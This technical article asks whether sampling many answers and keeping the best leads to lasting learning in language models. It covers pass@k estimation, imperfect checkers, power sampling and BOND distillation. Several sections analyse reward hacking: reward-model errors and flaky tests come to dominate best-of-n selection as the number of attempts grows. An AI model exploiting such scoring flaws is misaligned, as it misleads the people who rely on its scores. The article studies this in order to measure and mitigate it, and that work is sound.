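# Whether sampling many answers and keeping the best produces lasting learning in language models

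## What counts as lasting learning

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate answers partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get one right answer and one wrong one. Developers can raise scores by having a model answer each question many times and keeping the best result. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers. The higher scores do not by themselves show that the model has learned anything.

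Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10% of its attempts. If it makes sixteen independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^16, or about 19%. With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the system therefore succeeds about 81% of the time. But if the model gets the same problem in a new conversation and makes only one attempt, its chance of success is 10% again. To improve that chance, something from the earlier attempts has to carry over, whether it is the correct answer saved in a file, a note on what worked, or a change to the model itself.

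A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how probable each continuation of a text is. *Sampling* means drawing an answer according to those probabilities. An *attempt* is one complete answer or run, which papers also call a sample, a trial or a rollout. The *context window* is the text that the model can take into account while it writes, including the question and the conversation so far. A *session* is everything that happens within one context window, and a new session starts without the old one's text.

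A *selector* picks among the model's attempts. It can be a program that runs tests, a second model trained to score answers (a reward model), a majority vote, or a person. *Best-of-n* means drawing n attempts and returning the one the selector scores highest. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, but training does. *Fine-tuning* trains a finished model further on chosen examples, which makes similar text more probable. *Reinforcement learning* has the model produce attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A model is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while people use it.

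### One attempt and many

Researchers report results like the 10% and the 81% using two measures. *pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over a set of problems. *pass@k*, also known as coverage, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced the estimator of pass@k that later benchmarks adopted. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on public code, on 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. With the same weights, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts and the tests picked out a working one.

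Drawing exactly k attempts per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy number. So Chen and colleagues drew more than they needed (n = 200, for k up to 100), counted the c correct ones, and computed for each problem

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all k-sized groups of attempts that contain no correct one, and the average of the whole expression over the problems is pass@k. Take ten attempts of which one is correct, with k = 5. There are 252 groups of five, and 126 of them miss the correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. It is tempting to take the observed success rate of one in ten and compute 1 − 0.9^5 instead, which gives 41%. That shortcut comes out too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so a batch with too many successes raises the result by less than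 a batch with too few lowers it.

The formula only makes sense if the n attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of coding agents (models that work in a loop, running tools and reading the results) that violate this condition by using the number of unit tests in one submission as n and the number of passed tests as c. A single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 0.976, even though the program doesn't work.

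Even when calculated correctly, pass@k assumes a perfect selector, which Chen and colleagues describe as an oracle that knows the tests and chooses the best of k answers. A further-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the tests selected the answer. It solved 44.5% when the selector was instead the model's own average log-probability, which favours the answer whose words the model rated most likely. Selecting by log-probability therefore added 6.8 percentage points to the single-attempt result, compared with 39.8 for selecting by the tests.

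Average pass@1 also doesn't show how successes are distributed across problems, which matters because best-of-n helps only on problems the model already solves some of the time. A model with a pass@1 of 10% over a hundred problems may solve ten of them every time and the other ninety never, in which case it still solves only ten with sixteen attempts at each. If it instead has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, it solves about 81 of them with sixteen attempts.

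Pass@1, or perhaps a stricter measure, matters most to someone who will ask once and act on the answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass^k as the probability that all k attempts succeed. A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only 42% of the time. Increasing the number of attempts raises pass@k and lowers pass^k, even though the model hasn't changed.

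### Where a change can be kept

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts AI systems by where adaptation happens. It starts with the frozen system, which treats every query independently, and adds three levels: in-context, storage-based and parameter-based. The 10% problem looks different at each level.

A frozen system retains nothing from sixteen attempts that could help with the seventeenth. An in-context system may well do better than 10% on the seventeenth if the failed attempts and their error messages are still in its context window, but that gain ends with the session. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *Learning to Self-Evolve* that the typical deployed model loses its experience when the context resets, however many problems it has solved in a domain.

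A storage-based system keeps its weights fixed but can write to something outside the model, such as a file, a database or a library of skills, and read it in a later session. If the store holds the correct answer, the next morning's success comes from looking it up. If it holds a note on the method, it might help with other problems too. A parameter-based system changes its own parameters, usually the weights, in response to experience. Training on the one attempt that passed could raise the 10% success rate in every later session, with no file to read.

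Pacchiardi and colleagues reserve the term continual learning for systems that keep adapting by themselves, which excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions from a developer. But a developer's reinforcement learning on selected attempts changes the weights just as any other training does, and it hardly matters to the person on the second morning who scheduled the training run.

A weight update may not last as long as a saved text file, so the levels are not ordered by durability. Some methods update the weights on the problem being solved and then discard the update. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, orders the methods that work during deployment by how long their effects last. Polished answers last only for the episode, weight updates made during use last for a session, and changes to the harness (the prompts, tools, memory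 and code around the model) can accumulate indefinitely.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes test-time scaling from test-time learning. Test-time scaling uses more computation to get a better answer, and typically leaves no lasting change afterward. Test-time learning uses feedback to update some writable state, such as weights or a memory, which the running system then uses again. Best-of-n, which samples many answers and keeps the best, is a form of test-time scaling. Its selected answers make good training material, but if a developer saves them and trains on them months later, the model improves only through that later training.

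### Four questions for any claim of learning

Lasting learning, in the sense that matters for the second morning, is better performance in a new session, at an ordinary budget of attempts, because of earlier experience. Four questions test a claim of it:

- What state changed?
- Does the gain survive a new session at an ordinary budget?
- Does it transfer to new problems?
- Does it accumulate over rounds without loss elsewhere?

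If no state changed, there was no lasting learning. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, count an agent as self-evolving only if its updates have a persistent effect on how it acts. But a changed state is weak evidence by itself. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the path from a stored record to better behaviour into four steps: the record remains in the store, the system finds it, the model uses it, and using it improves the outcome. If any step fails, the memory can fill up without raising the success rate. Enlarging the store can even hurt performance, because more entries compete for retrieval.

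A test of whether learning survives needs a fresh session and the same number of attempts before and after. If the system made one attempt before and makes sixteen afterwards, the comparison measures the effect of the fifteen extra attempts. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a result close to the 10% example. An agent built on the frozen model Mistral Large tried 97 tasks four times each. Without memory, it succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, and its success rate varied between trials only because of random sampling. Two versions that could access stored feedback reached about 10% and 17%. The interval around the smaller gain runs from 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, so its size is uncertain. The agent had also met these tasks before, so the result doesn't show whether the gains transfer to new ones.

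Help during the test can also be mistaken for learning. *AhaBench* (2026) keeps a later test fixed and varies the experience before it. Earlier experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, but every model lost much of its gain from hints once the hints were removed.

A gain can also fade. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes measuring retention by dividing the advantage that remains after a delay and other tasks by the advantage right after learning. If experience raises the success rate on the 10% problem to 40%, and a month of unrelated work lowers it to 25%, the system has kept 15 of the 30 points it gained, or half. The ratio is meaningless if there was no initial gain, which separates forgetting from never having learned.

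The same paper distinguishes three degrees of transfer: to a repeat of the original episode, to an unseen variant from the same family, and to a different task that shares some structure. A saved answer helps only with the repeat. *Learning to Self-Evolve* gives an example of the second degree, in which one model rewrites the instructions for a second, frozen model based on how the second model did on earlier questions. On questions about five databases, the frozen model's average accuracy was 57.2% with its starting instructions and 67.3% with the rewritten ones. The questions used for rewriting and for testing came from the same databases, so the result is little evidence of how well the rewritten instructions would work on an unfamiliar one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* cites work in which raw records of past attempts made performance on new tasks worse, while more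 abstract lessons did not.

Accumulation is the hardest of the four to establish, because it takes many rounds and repeated testing on old tasks. Gao and colleagues describe a measure called backward transfer, which is the average change in performance on earlier tasks since the system learned each one. A system that scored 60% on task A just after learning it, and 52% after going on to learn task B, has a backward transfer of −8 points. Updating weights is known to risk catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes old abilities. Adding or deleting entries in an external store can also lower performance on earlier tasks, even though the weights don't change. Gao and colleagues found that the great majority of benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, so those benchmarks cannot detect either problem.

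A higher best-of-n score does not by itself establish lasting learning. Suppose a laboratory reports a rise from 81% to 94% on the problem that the model solves in 10% of single attempts. Training could have raised the single-attempt chance to 16%, with sixteen attempts as before, or the laboratory could have given the unchanged model 27 attempts. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, so it cannot identify a changed state. It also includes the extra attempts, so it does not measure performance at an ordinary budget, and it covers one problem on one occasion, so it cannot show transfer or accumulation. On a real task, where the selector is imperfect, a better selector could also raise the score. So could a different sampling temperature, which controls how varied the attempts are. The 2021 Codex study by Chen and colleagues found that, for one small Codex model, a temperature of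 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100.

A high score without best-of-n doesn't establish learning either. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, note that a generally strong system can do well on a long series of tasks without learning from them, so their benchmark subtracts what the same system achieves without its history. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends a similar comparison between a run that keeps its accumulated experience and one that starts the matching task after a reset. Both runs need the same model, tools and amount of computation. For the 10% problem, this means comparing single attempts with and without whatever the system retained from the first day, and repeating both enough times to distinguish a real difference from luck.

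## Repeated sampling from an unchanged model

The simplest way to use many attempts is to sample them from a model, pick one, and leave the model unchanged. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how well this works on five sets of problems: school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), formal proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify (MiniF2F), competitive programming (CodeContests), and real bug reports from software projects (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. Every attempt at a problem started from the same prompt, without access to the others, so the attempts differed only because of random sampling.

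Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, where one attempt is a long session of editing code, sampling stopped at 250 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Sampling could also be cheap. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

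Some very weak models solved far more problems when given more attempts. Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Part of that gain may be luck, since many MATH answers are short numbers and 10,000 guesses will hit some of them. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K attempts by a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found sound reasoning in over 90%. On CodeContests, however, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because the models had seen little code in training.

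### How coverage grows

Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of coverage often follows a power law in the number of attempts k, log(coverage) ≈ a·k^b. This is odd, because the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem should fall much faster than a power law. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 1 in 38,000.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). This is still about 1% at k = 100, and doubling the attempts only halves it. Nearly all of the remaining failures come from a few problems with tiny success probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues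 proved that a power law appears for large k when the density of success probabilities follows a power law near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. They also confirmed on 128 MATH problems that the failure rate on each individual problem falls quickly. So after the first few dozen attempts, further sampling mostly helps with a shrinking set of very hard problems.

That makes the curve hard to forecast from a small test. If a model solves one problem once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 100,000, it will usually fail both in a test of sixteen attempts each. With 1,000 attempts at each, it has a 63% chance of solving the first at least once and a 1% chance of solving the second. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) made more accurate forecasts than earlier curve-fitting by assuming that success probabilities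 follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). They also suggested using a larger share of the test attempts on the hardest problems.

The forecast still depends on that assumption. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per problem do not in general determine pass@k for k above n. Even unlimited problems would not fix this, because they make the same counts more precise without adding the missing information. Using Brown and colleagues' published attempts, they calculated which failure rates at 1,000 attempts were compatible with the results from 16 attempts per problem. The highest compatible rate was over 2,600 times the lowest for Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, and 1.5 times the lowest in the narrowest of their four cases. With 64 attempts per problem, the MATH ranges shrank to about 3%.

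Newer models on harder problems show the same flattening. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check and a guesser will almost never hit. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), the research group describes running GPT-5 on 290 of the problems 32 times:

| Runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
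| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

The first doubling added 5.4 percentage points and the last added 1.5. Epoch AI then took ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another hundred attempts at each, but it solved none of them. This doesn't prove they were impossible for GPT-5. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. Some of the problems may also have been faulty, since Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 7% when it released the benchmark.

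A different model later raised the score. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the same tiers of a revised version of the benchmark. On the hardest tier, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% both for ten runs of GPT-5.4 combined and for the Pro version of that model alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the newer model on that tier. The revision prevents an exact comparison across versions, but the jump is far larger than any gain GPT-5 made in the last few doublings.

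The benefit of repeated sampling also depends on the type of task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long run with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks in medicine and expert knowledge, and least on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment such as a codebase. One likely reason is that a software task may need most of the budget in a single run before anything works.

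A developer who expects heavy sampling might also train a different model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fixed the compute budgets for training and for answering, and let smaller models make proportionally more attempts. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rules recommend. The tests covered only simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters.

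### What best-of-n does to the distribution of answers

Coverage concerns whether a good answer turns up. The selector then changes which answers come out, and when scores are continuous (so that ties never happen) the change has an exact form. Write p(y) for the density with which the model produces answer y, and F(y) for the share of its answers that score lower than y. For best-of-n to return y, one attempt has to produce it and the other n − 1 all have to score lower, which happens with probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n attempts could be the winner, so the density of the returned answer is

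n · F(y)^(n−1) · p(y)

At n = 16, an answer that beats all the others becomes 16 times as likely as before, while an answer of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Only the top 17% of answers (those above F ≈ 0.83) become more likely.

Best-of-n sampling can make a given output at most n times as likely. If a model produces a particular proof once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million runs, however good the selector is.

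The usual measure of how far a new distribution q has moved from the original p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over answers drawn from q. Here q/p is n·F^(n−1), so the divergence equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F for a returned answer. For a single attempt F is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n attempts it is the largest of n such numbers, whose logarithm averages −1/n. That gives

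log n − (n − 1)/n

or 2.773 − 0.9375 ≈ 1.84 nats at n = 16 (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The divergence grows slowly. A baseline for TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model on one problem at a time, used 25,600 attempts, and even there the formula gives only about 9.15 nats.

For text, this number is an upper bound, because a model can produce the same answer twice and different answers can get the same score. If each attempt also gets a random number to break ties, the pairs of answer and random number have a continuous ranking, and the formula holds exactly for them. Discarding the random numbers cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence for the answers themselves is the same or smaller. If a model always gives one answer, best-of-n changes nothing and the divergence is zero. In the running example, with a 10% success rate and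 a perfect checker, sixteen attempts raise the chance of a right answer from 10% to 81%. Counting only whether an answer is right, that is a divergence of about 1.42 nats.

### A checker that makes mistakes

A slightly inaccurate checker might pass every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Suppose the system returns the first attempt that passes, and the model has a 10% success rate on a problem. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker passes all 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right 100 times out of 145, or about 69% of the time.

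More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are right, which stays at 69%. With sixteen attempts, something passes 92% of the time and the system gives a right answer 63% of the time, compared with 81% for a perfect checker. With a hundred attempts, something almost always passes, and the system gives a right answer 69% of the time. This limit falls quickly on harder problems, which are the ones where people most want extra attempts. If only 1% of attempts are correct, answers accepted by the same checker are right just 17% of the time.

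Brown and colleagues found a large gap between generating a correct answer to a mathematics problem and selecting it. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When majority voting or a reward model chose the answer, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

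Majority voting fails here because a rare correct answer can't win a vote. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) gives an example from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Among sixteen attempts at a problem about stickers on a die, seven gave 13 and only one gave the right answer, 29. The correct attempt had the lowest entropy, meaning the model was least uncertain about its next words, so selecting by lowest entropy found it. But this is one problem chosen to illustrate a method, and a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

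Software tests are better selectors than votes, but they can pass wrong code and fail correct code. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. Of 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues examined, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution listed as correct. On such problems, extra attempts partly give the model more chances to pass because of a quirk in the tests.

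Better selectors recover part of the gap. In the competitive-programming experiments of *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model made eight attempts and then judged them itself. Judging each attempt eight times instead of once raised accuracy from about 43% to 48%. A perfect choice among the eight would have given about 54%, so repeated judging closed less than half of the gap. A verifier that reads all the candidates together can use information that isn't available when scoring them one at a time. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports that such a verifier improved best-of-64 accuracy on hard mathematics by up to 6% over other verifiers.

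### When more attempts make the choice worse

A pass-or-fail checker with a fixed error rate limits how high accuracy can go. With a reward model that gives scores, accuracy can rise for a while and then fall as the number of attempts grows. This is called *over-optimisation*, or reward hacking. The winning score gets more extreme with more attempts, and an extreme score may reflect a mistake by the reward model more than a good answer.

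Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring correct attempt and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct attempts, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. Best-of-2 then beats a single attempt if correct attempts score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w). With thousands of attempts, the winner comes from the far upper end of the scores, where most attempts belong to the group with the wider curve. If that group is the wrong attempts (σ_w > σ_c), accuracy eventually falls towards zero, even if correct attempts score higher on average.

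The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If the standard deviation is 1 for correct attempts and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 7 when the means are 1 apart and about 3,000 when they are 2 apart. A reward model that separates right from wrong twice as well can therefore be used with hundreds of times as many attempts. The formula gives only a rough estimate of the best n, and it ignores how rare correct attempts are. When only a tenth are correct, the wrong ones have nine times as many chances to get an unusually high score, so the crossover comes earlier.

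Yano and colleagues tested this by scoring the attempts from Brown and colleagues with six reward models. Correct attempts had higher average scores, but wrong attempts often had more variable ones, the combination that leads to over-optimisation. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell. Even where the top-scoring attempt is eventually more likely to be correct as n grows, the theory predicts that the error rate falls as a power of n, much more slowly than with a perfect selector.

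One remedy is to stop sampling early. Yano and colleagues' method fits two bell curves to the scores so far, without labels showing which answers are correct, then estimates n* and stops once sampling has passed it. With a reward model especially prone to over-optimisation, the method beat ordinary best-of-n on the affected problems and used fewer attempts. It did not improve accuracy on problems where accuracy kept rising. It also has to assume that the higher-scoring group is the correct one.

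Another is *soft best-of-n*, which draws n attempts and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the attempt's score and T is a temperature. When T is close to zero, this is ordinary best-of-n, and when T is very large, it amounts to a single random attempt. If three attempts score 2.0, 1.9 and 0, ordinary best-of-n always returns the first. Soft best-of-n with T = 1 returns them 49%, 44% and 7% of the time, so a difference of 0.1, which may well be noise, changes the odds only slightly. As n grows, the probability of returning an answer approaches its original probability times exp(r/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Of all distributions, this one has the highest average score after subtracting a penalty of T for each nat of divergence from the original model.

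Someone still has to choose T. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses validation data to set parameters like T for each dataset. Softening also can't compensate for a reward model whose errors are extreme enough. Yano and colleagues cite an argument by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso that a penalty on divergence doesn't remove the problem when a reward model's errors have heavy tails.

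### Power sampling

Most of the selectors so far use information from outside the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use only the model's own probabilities, and their method returns a single answer with no checker or training. The goal is to draw answers from p^α, the model's distribution raised to a power and rescaled. With α = 4, the value they use, a complete answer that was originally twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely.

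Power sampling is different from lowering the sampling temperature. Lowering the temperature sharpens each choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), while power sampling sharpens whole answers. In a simplified version of Karan and Du's example, with α = 2, a model can start with *a*, which leads to one answer with probability 0.40, or with *b*, which leads to three answers with probability 0.20 each, or 0.60 in total. Lowering the temperature squares the probabilities of the first steps, giving 0.40² = 0.16 for *a* and 0.60² = 0.36 for *b*, so it favors *b*. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete answers, giving 0.40² = 0.16 for *a* and 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 for *b*, so it favors *a*, which leads to the most likely answer. In a reasoning problem, *b* might be an opening that looks natural but leads to many mediocre arguments.

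Nobody can compute p^α over all possible texts, so the method samples from it approximately with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs to know a distribution only up to a constant. The model first writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there on. It computes the ratio of the new version's probability to the old one's under p^α, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each version. If the ratio is at least 1, the new version replaces the old one; otherwise, it does so with probability equal to the ratio. After ten such steps, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats on the longer text.

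Karan and Du compared this with ordinary sampling, low temperature, and GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the weights. They trained the GRPO versions on MATH problems. The accuracies, in percent, for two of their three models were:

| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
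| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

With power sampling, the frozen Qwen model came within four points of the trained one on mathematics. But low temperature, which needs no extra compute, accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling added. Power sampling's largest win over GRPO was on code with Phi, in large part because GRPO training on mathematics had lowered that model's coding score below where it started. A comparison with a GRPO model trained on code is needed to show whether power sampling can match reinforcement learning at coding.

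When Karan and Du drew k answers to each MATH500 problem from the Qwen model, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1, and at high k it matched the original model. GRPO's pass@k levelled off lower because its answers had become more alike. Power sampling thus raised the single-answer score and kept the variety that best-of-n needs.

Power sampling requires extra computation for every question. In these experiments it generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, many of them in sequence because each rewrite starts from the result of the last. Karan and Du estimate that this takes roughly as much computation as one pass of GRPO training over the same number of problems, assuming eight attempts at each. Once trained, however, the GRPO model answers new questions without the extra computation.

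### After the call

When the call ends, the user has the chosen answer, but the model's weights are unchanged. The rejected attempts and their scores are lost unless someone saves them. Answering the same question the next day requires generating all the attempts again, or repeating the rewrites in the case of power sampling. After 32 runs through FrontierMath, GPT-5's single-run solve rate was still about 29%.

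Brown and colleagues published their attempts, and in 2026 both Yano and colleagues and Singh and Singh used them to get new results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced many of those attempts, but doing so did not make it better at mathematics.

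## Training a model to match its own best-of-n answers

A developer can fine-tune a model on correct attempts like those Brown and colleagues saved, so that later users get some of the benefit of best-of-n from a single attempt. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, describe fine-tuning as doing the computation for inference (running the model to find an answer) during training instead of for every input.

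The approach dates back to at least 2017, when Anthony, Tian and Barber described expert iteration, in which a program trains on the results of its own search and then searches again with the improved version. STaR, from Zelikman and colleagues in 2022, applied a similar loop to language models. The model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the correct final answer, then repeats the process. ReST and ReST-EM are later variants. Sampling independent solutions and training on the correct ones is also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper.

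### BOND

Summaries and chat replies are rarely just right or wrong, so developers often score them with a reward model. In *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model so that one sample from it would resemble the best of n samples from the original. BOND stands for best-of-n distillation. Distillation means training a model to produce directly what would otherwise take more computation.

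The training target is the distribution of best-of-n answers, which multiplies each answer's original density by n·F^(n−1) when no two answers tie. Sessa and colleagues also derived an exact formula for text, where a model can write the same answer twice. If π(y) is the original probability of answer y, best-of-n returns it with probability

π(y) · P≤(y)^(n−1) · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)), where r = P<(y) / P≤(y)

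P<(y) is the share of the model's answers that score below y, and P≤(y) also includes those that score the same. Suppose a problem has one right answer, the model gives it 10% of the time, and the selector always ranks it first. For that answer, P≤ is 1 and r is 0.9. With n = 4, the bracket is 3.439, so best-of-4 gives the right answer 34.4% of the time.

Training can only bring a model close to this target, and two divergences measure how close. The *forward* divergence averages log(target/model) over answers drawn from the target, and it is large when the model rarely produces answers that the target often produces. The *backward* divergence averages log(model/target) over answers drawn from the model, and it is large when the model produces answers that the target rarely would.

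Suppose the target uses two solution methods equally often. A model that always uses one of them has a backward divergence of log 2, or 0.69, but an infinite forward divergence, because it never uses the other. A model that uses each method a quarter of the time and writes nonsense the rest of the time has a forward divergence of 0.69 and an infinite backward divergence. Reducing only the forward divergence can therefore leave a model that still gives many poor answers, while reducing only the backward divergence can leave one that always uses the same method.

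To reduce the forward divergence, the developer draws n answers, keeps the best, and fine-tunes the model on it. Reducing the backward divergence is a form of reinforcement learning. The model in training writes an answer and gets a reward of log P≤(y), which depends on how that answer ranks among the original model's answers. A penalty with strength 1/(n−1) limits how far the model drifts from the original, so a larger n allows more drift.

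This reward is 0 for the best possible answer, −0.69 for a median one, and −4.6 for one at the first percentile. Improving a first-percentile answer to a median one therefore raises the reward far more than improving a median answer to the best possible one. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this and the use of ranks instead of raw scores make reward hacking less likely. But using ranks doesn't help if the reward model scores a bad answer highest.

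BOND minimises the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average of the two divergences. Sessa and colleagues tested it by training T5, an older Google language model, to summarise articles with n = 8. They estimated each answer's rank from 16 samples per prompt. Equal weights reduced both divergences. The model's answers ranked lower when it was trained with the forward divergence alone.

Training directly with a large n is difficult. The forward part needs n samples for every training example, and the formula raises the estimated ranks to the power n−1, which magnifies any errors in them. BOND avoids these problems by taking small steps. If n answers are each already the best of n, the best of them is the best of n² original answers. The developer can therefore train the model toward the best-of-2 answers of a reference copy, called the anchor, then update the anchor to the improved model and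 repeat.

In the summarisation experiments, runs with a fixed anchor and n = 4, 8 or 16 levelled off, and those with the smallest n did so first. Runs with a moving anchor and n = 2 or 4 kept improving, and they gained about as much per unit of divergence from the original model as the fixed-anchor runs did.

The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt: one from the model and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the model on the better anchor answer, and penalises the model's own answer by log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers. The penalty is log 16 because a median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, which makes its average penalty log 2 and matches the ideal reward of −0.69. The anchor moves gradually toward the model's current weights, for example 2% of the way at each step. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this gradual update reached the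 same reward as updating the anchor every 50 steps, with less drift from the original model.

J-BOND also achieved a better trade-off between reward and drift than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train several open models, including Gemma 1.1. Most of the published results are curves of the reward that J-BOND was optimising. They show that a single sample can reach a higher score, but they are weaker evidence of whether people would prefer it. Sessa and colleagues note that Gemma 1.1 7B beat Mistral 7B in safety and instruction following, though the two models differ in much more than this algorithm.

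### Learning from the worst answers as well

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared ways of imitating the same target. They measured success by *win rate*, the chance that an answer from the new model scores higher than one from the original. Best-of-n itself has a win rate of n/(n+1). With n = 8, the best of eight samples is compared with one more sample from the original model, and the highest-scoring of the nine is among the eight with probability 8/9, or about 89%. They also proved that best-of-n is close to ideal by this measure, since no other way of favouring high-scoring answers beats its win rate by as much as one percentage point at the same divergence from the original model.

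The experiments used Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on two tasks: summarising posts and replying to a single message in a dialogue. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an existing reward model ranked them.

Fine-tuning on the best of eight sampled answers improved the original model only marginally. With unlimited data, this method would reach the best-of-n distribution exactly, so the problem is how much data it needs. If a model trains on its own randomly chosen answers, the updates cancel out on average. Choosing the best of eight adds a consistent push in a useful direction, but this push can be small compared with the noise, since most of a chosen answer's content has nothing to do with why it was chosen.

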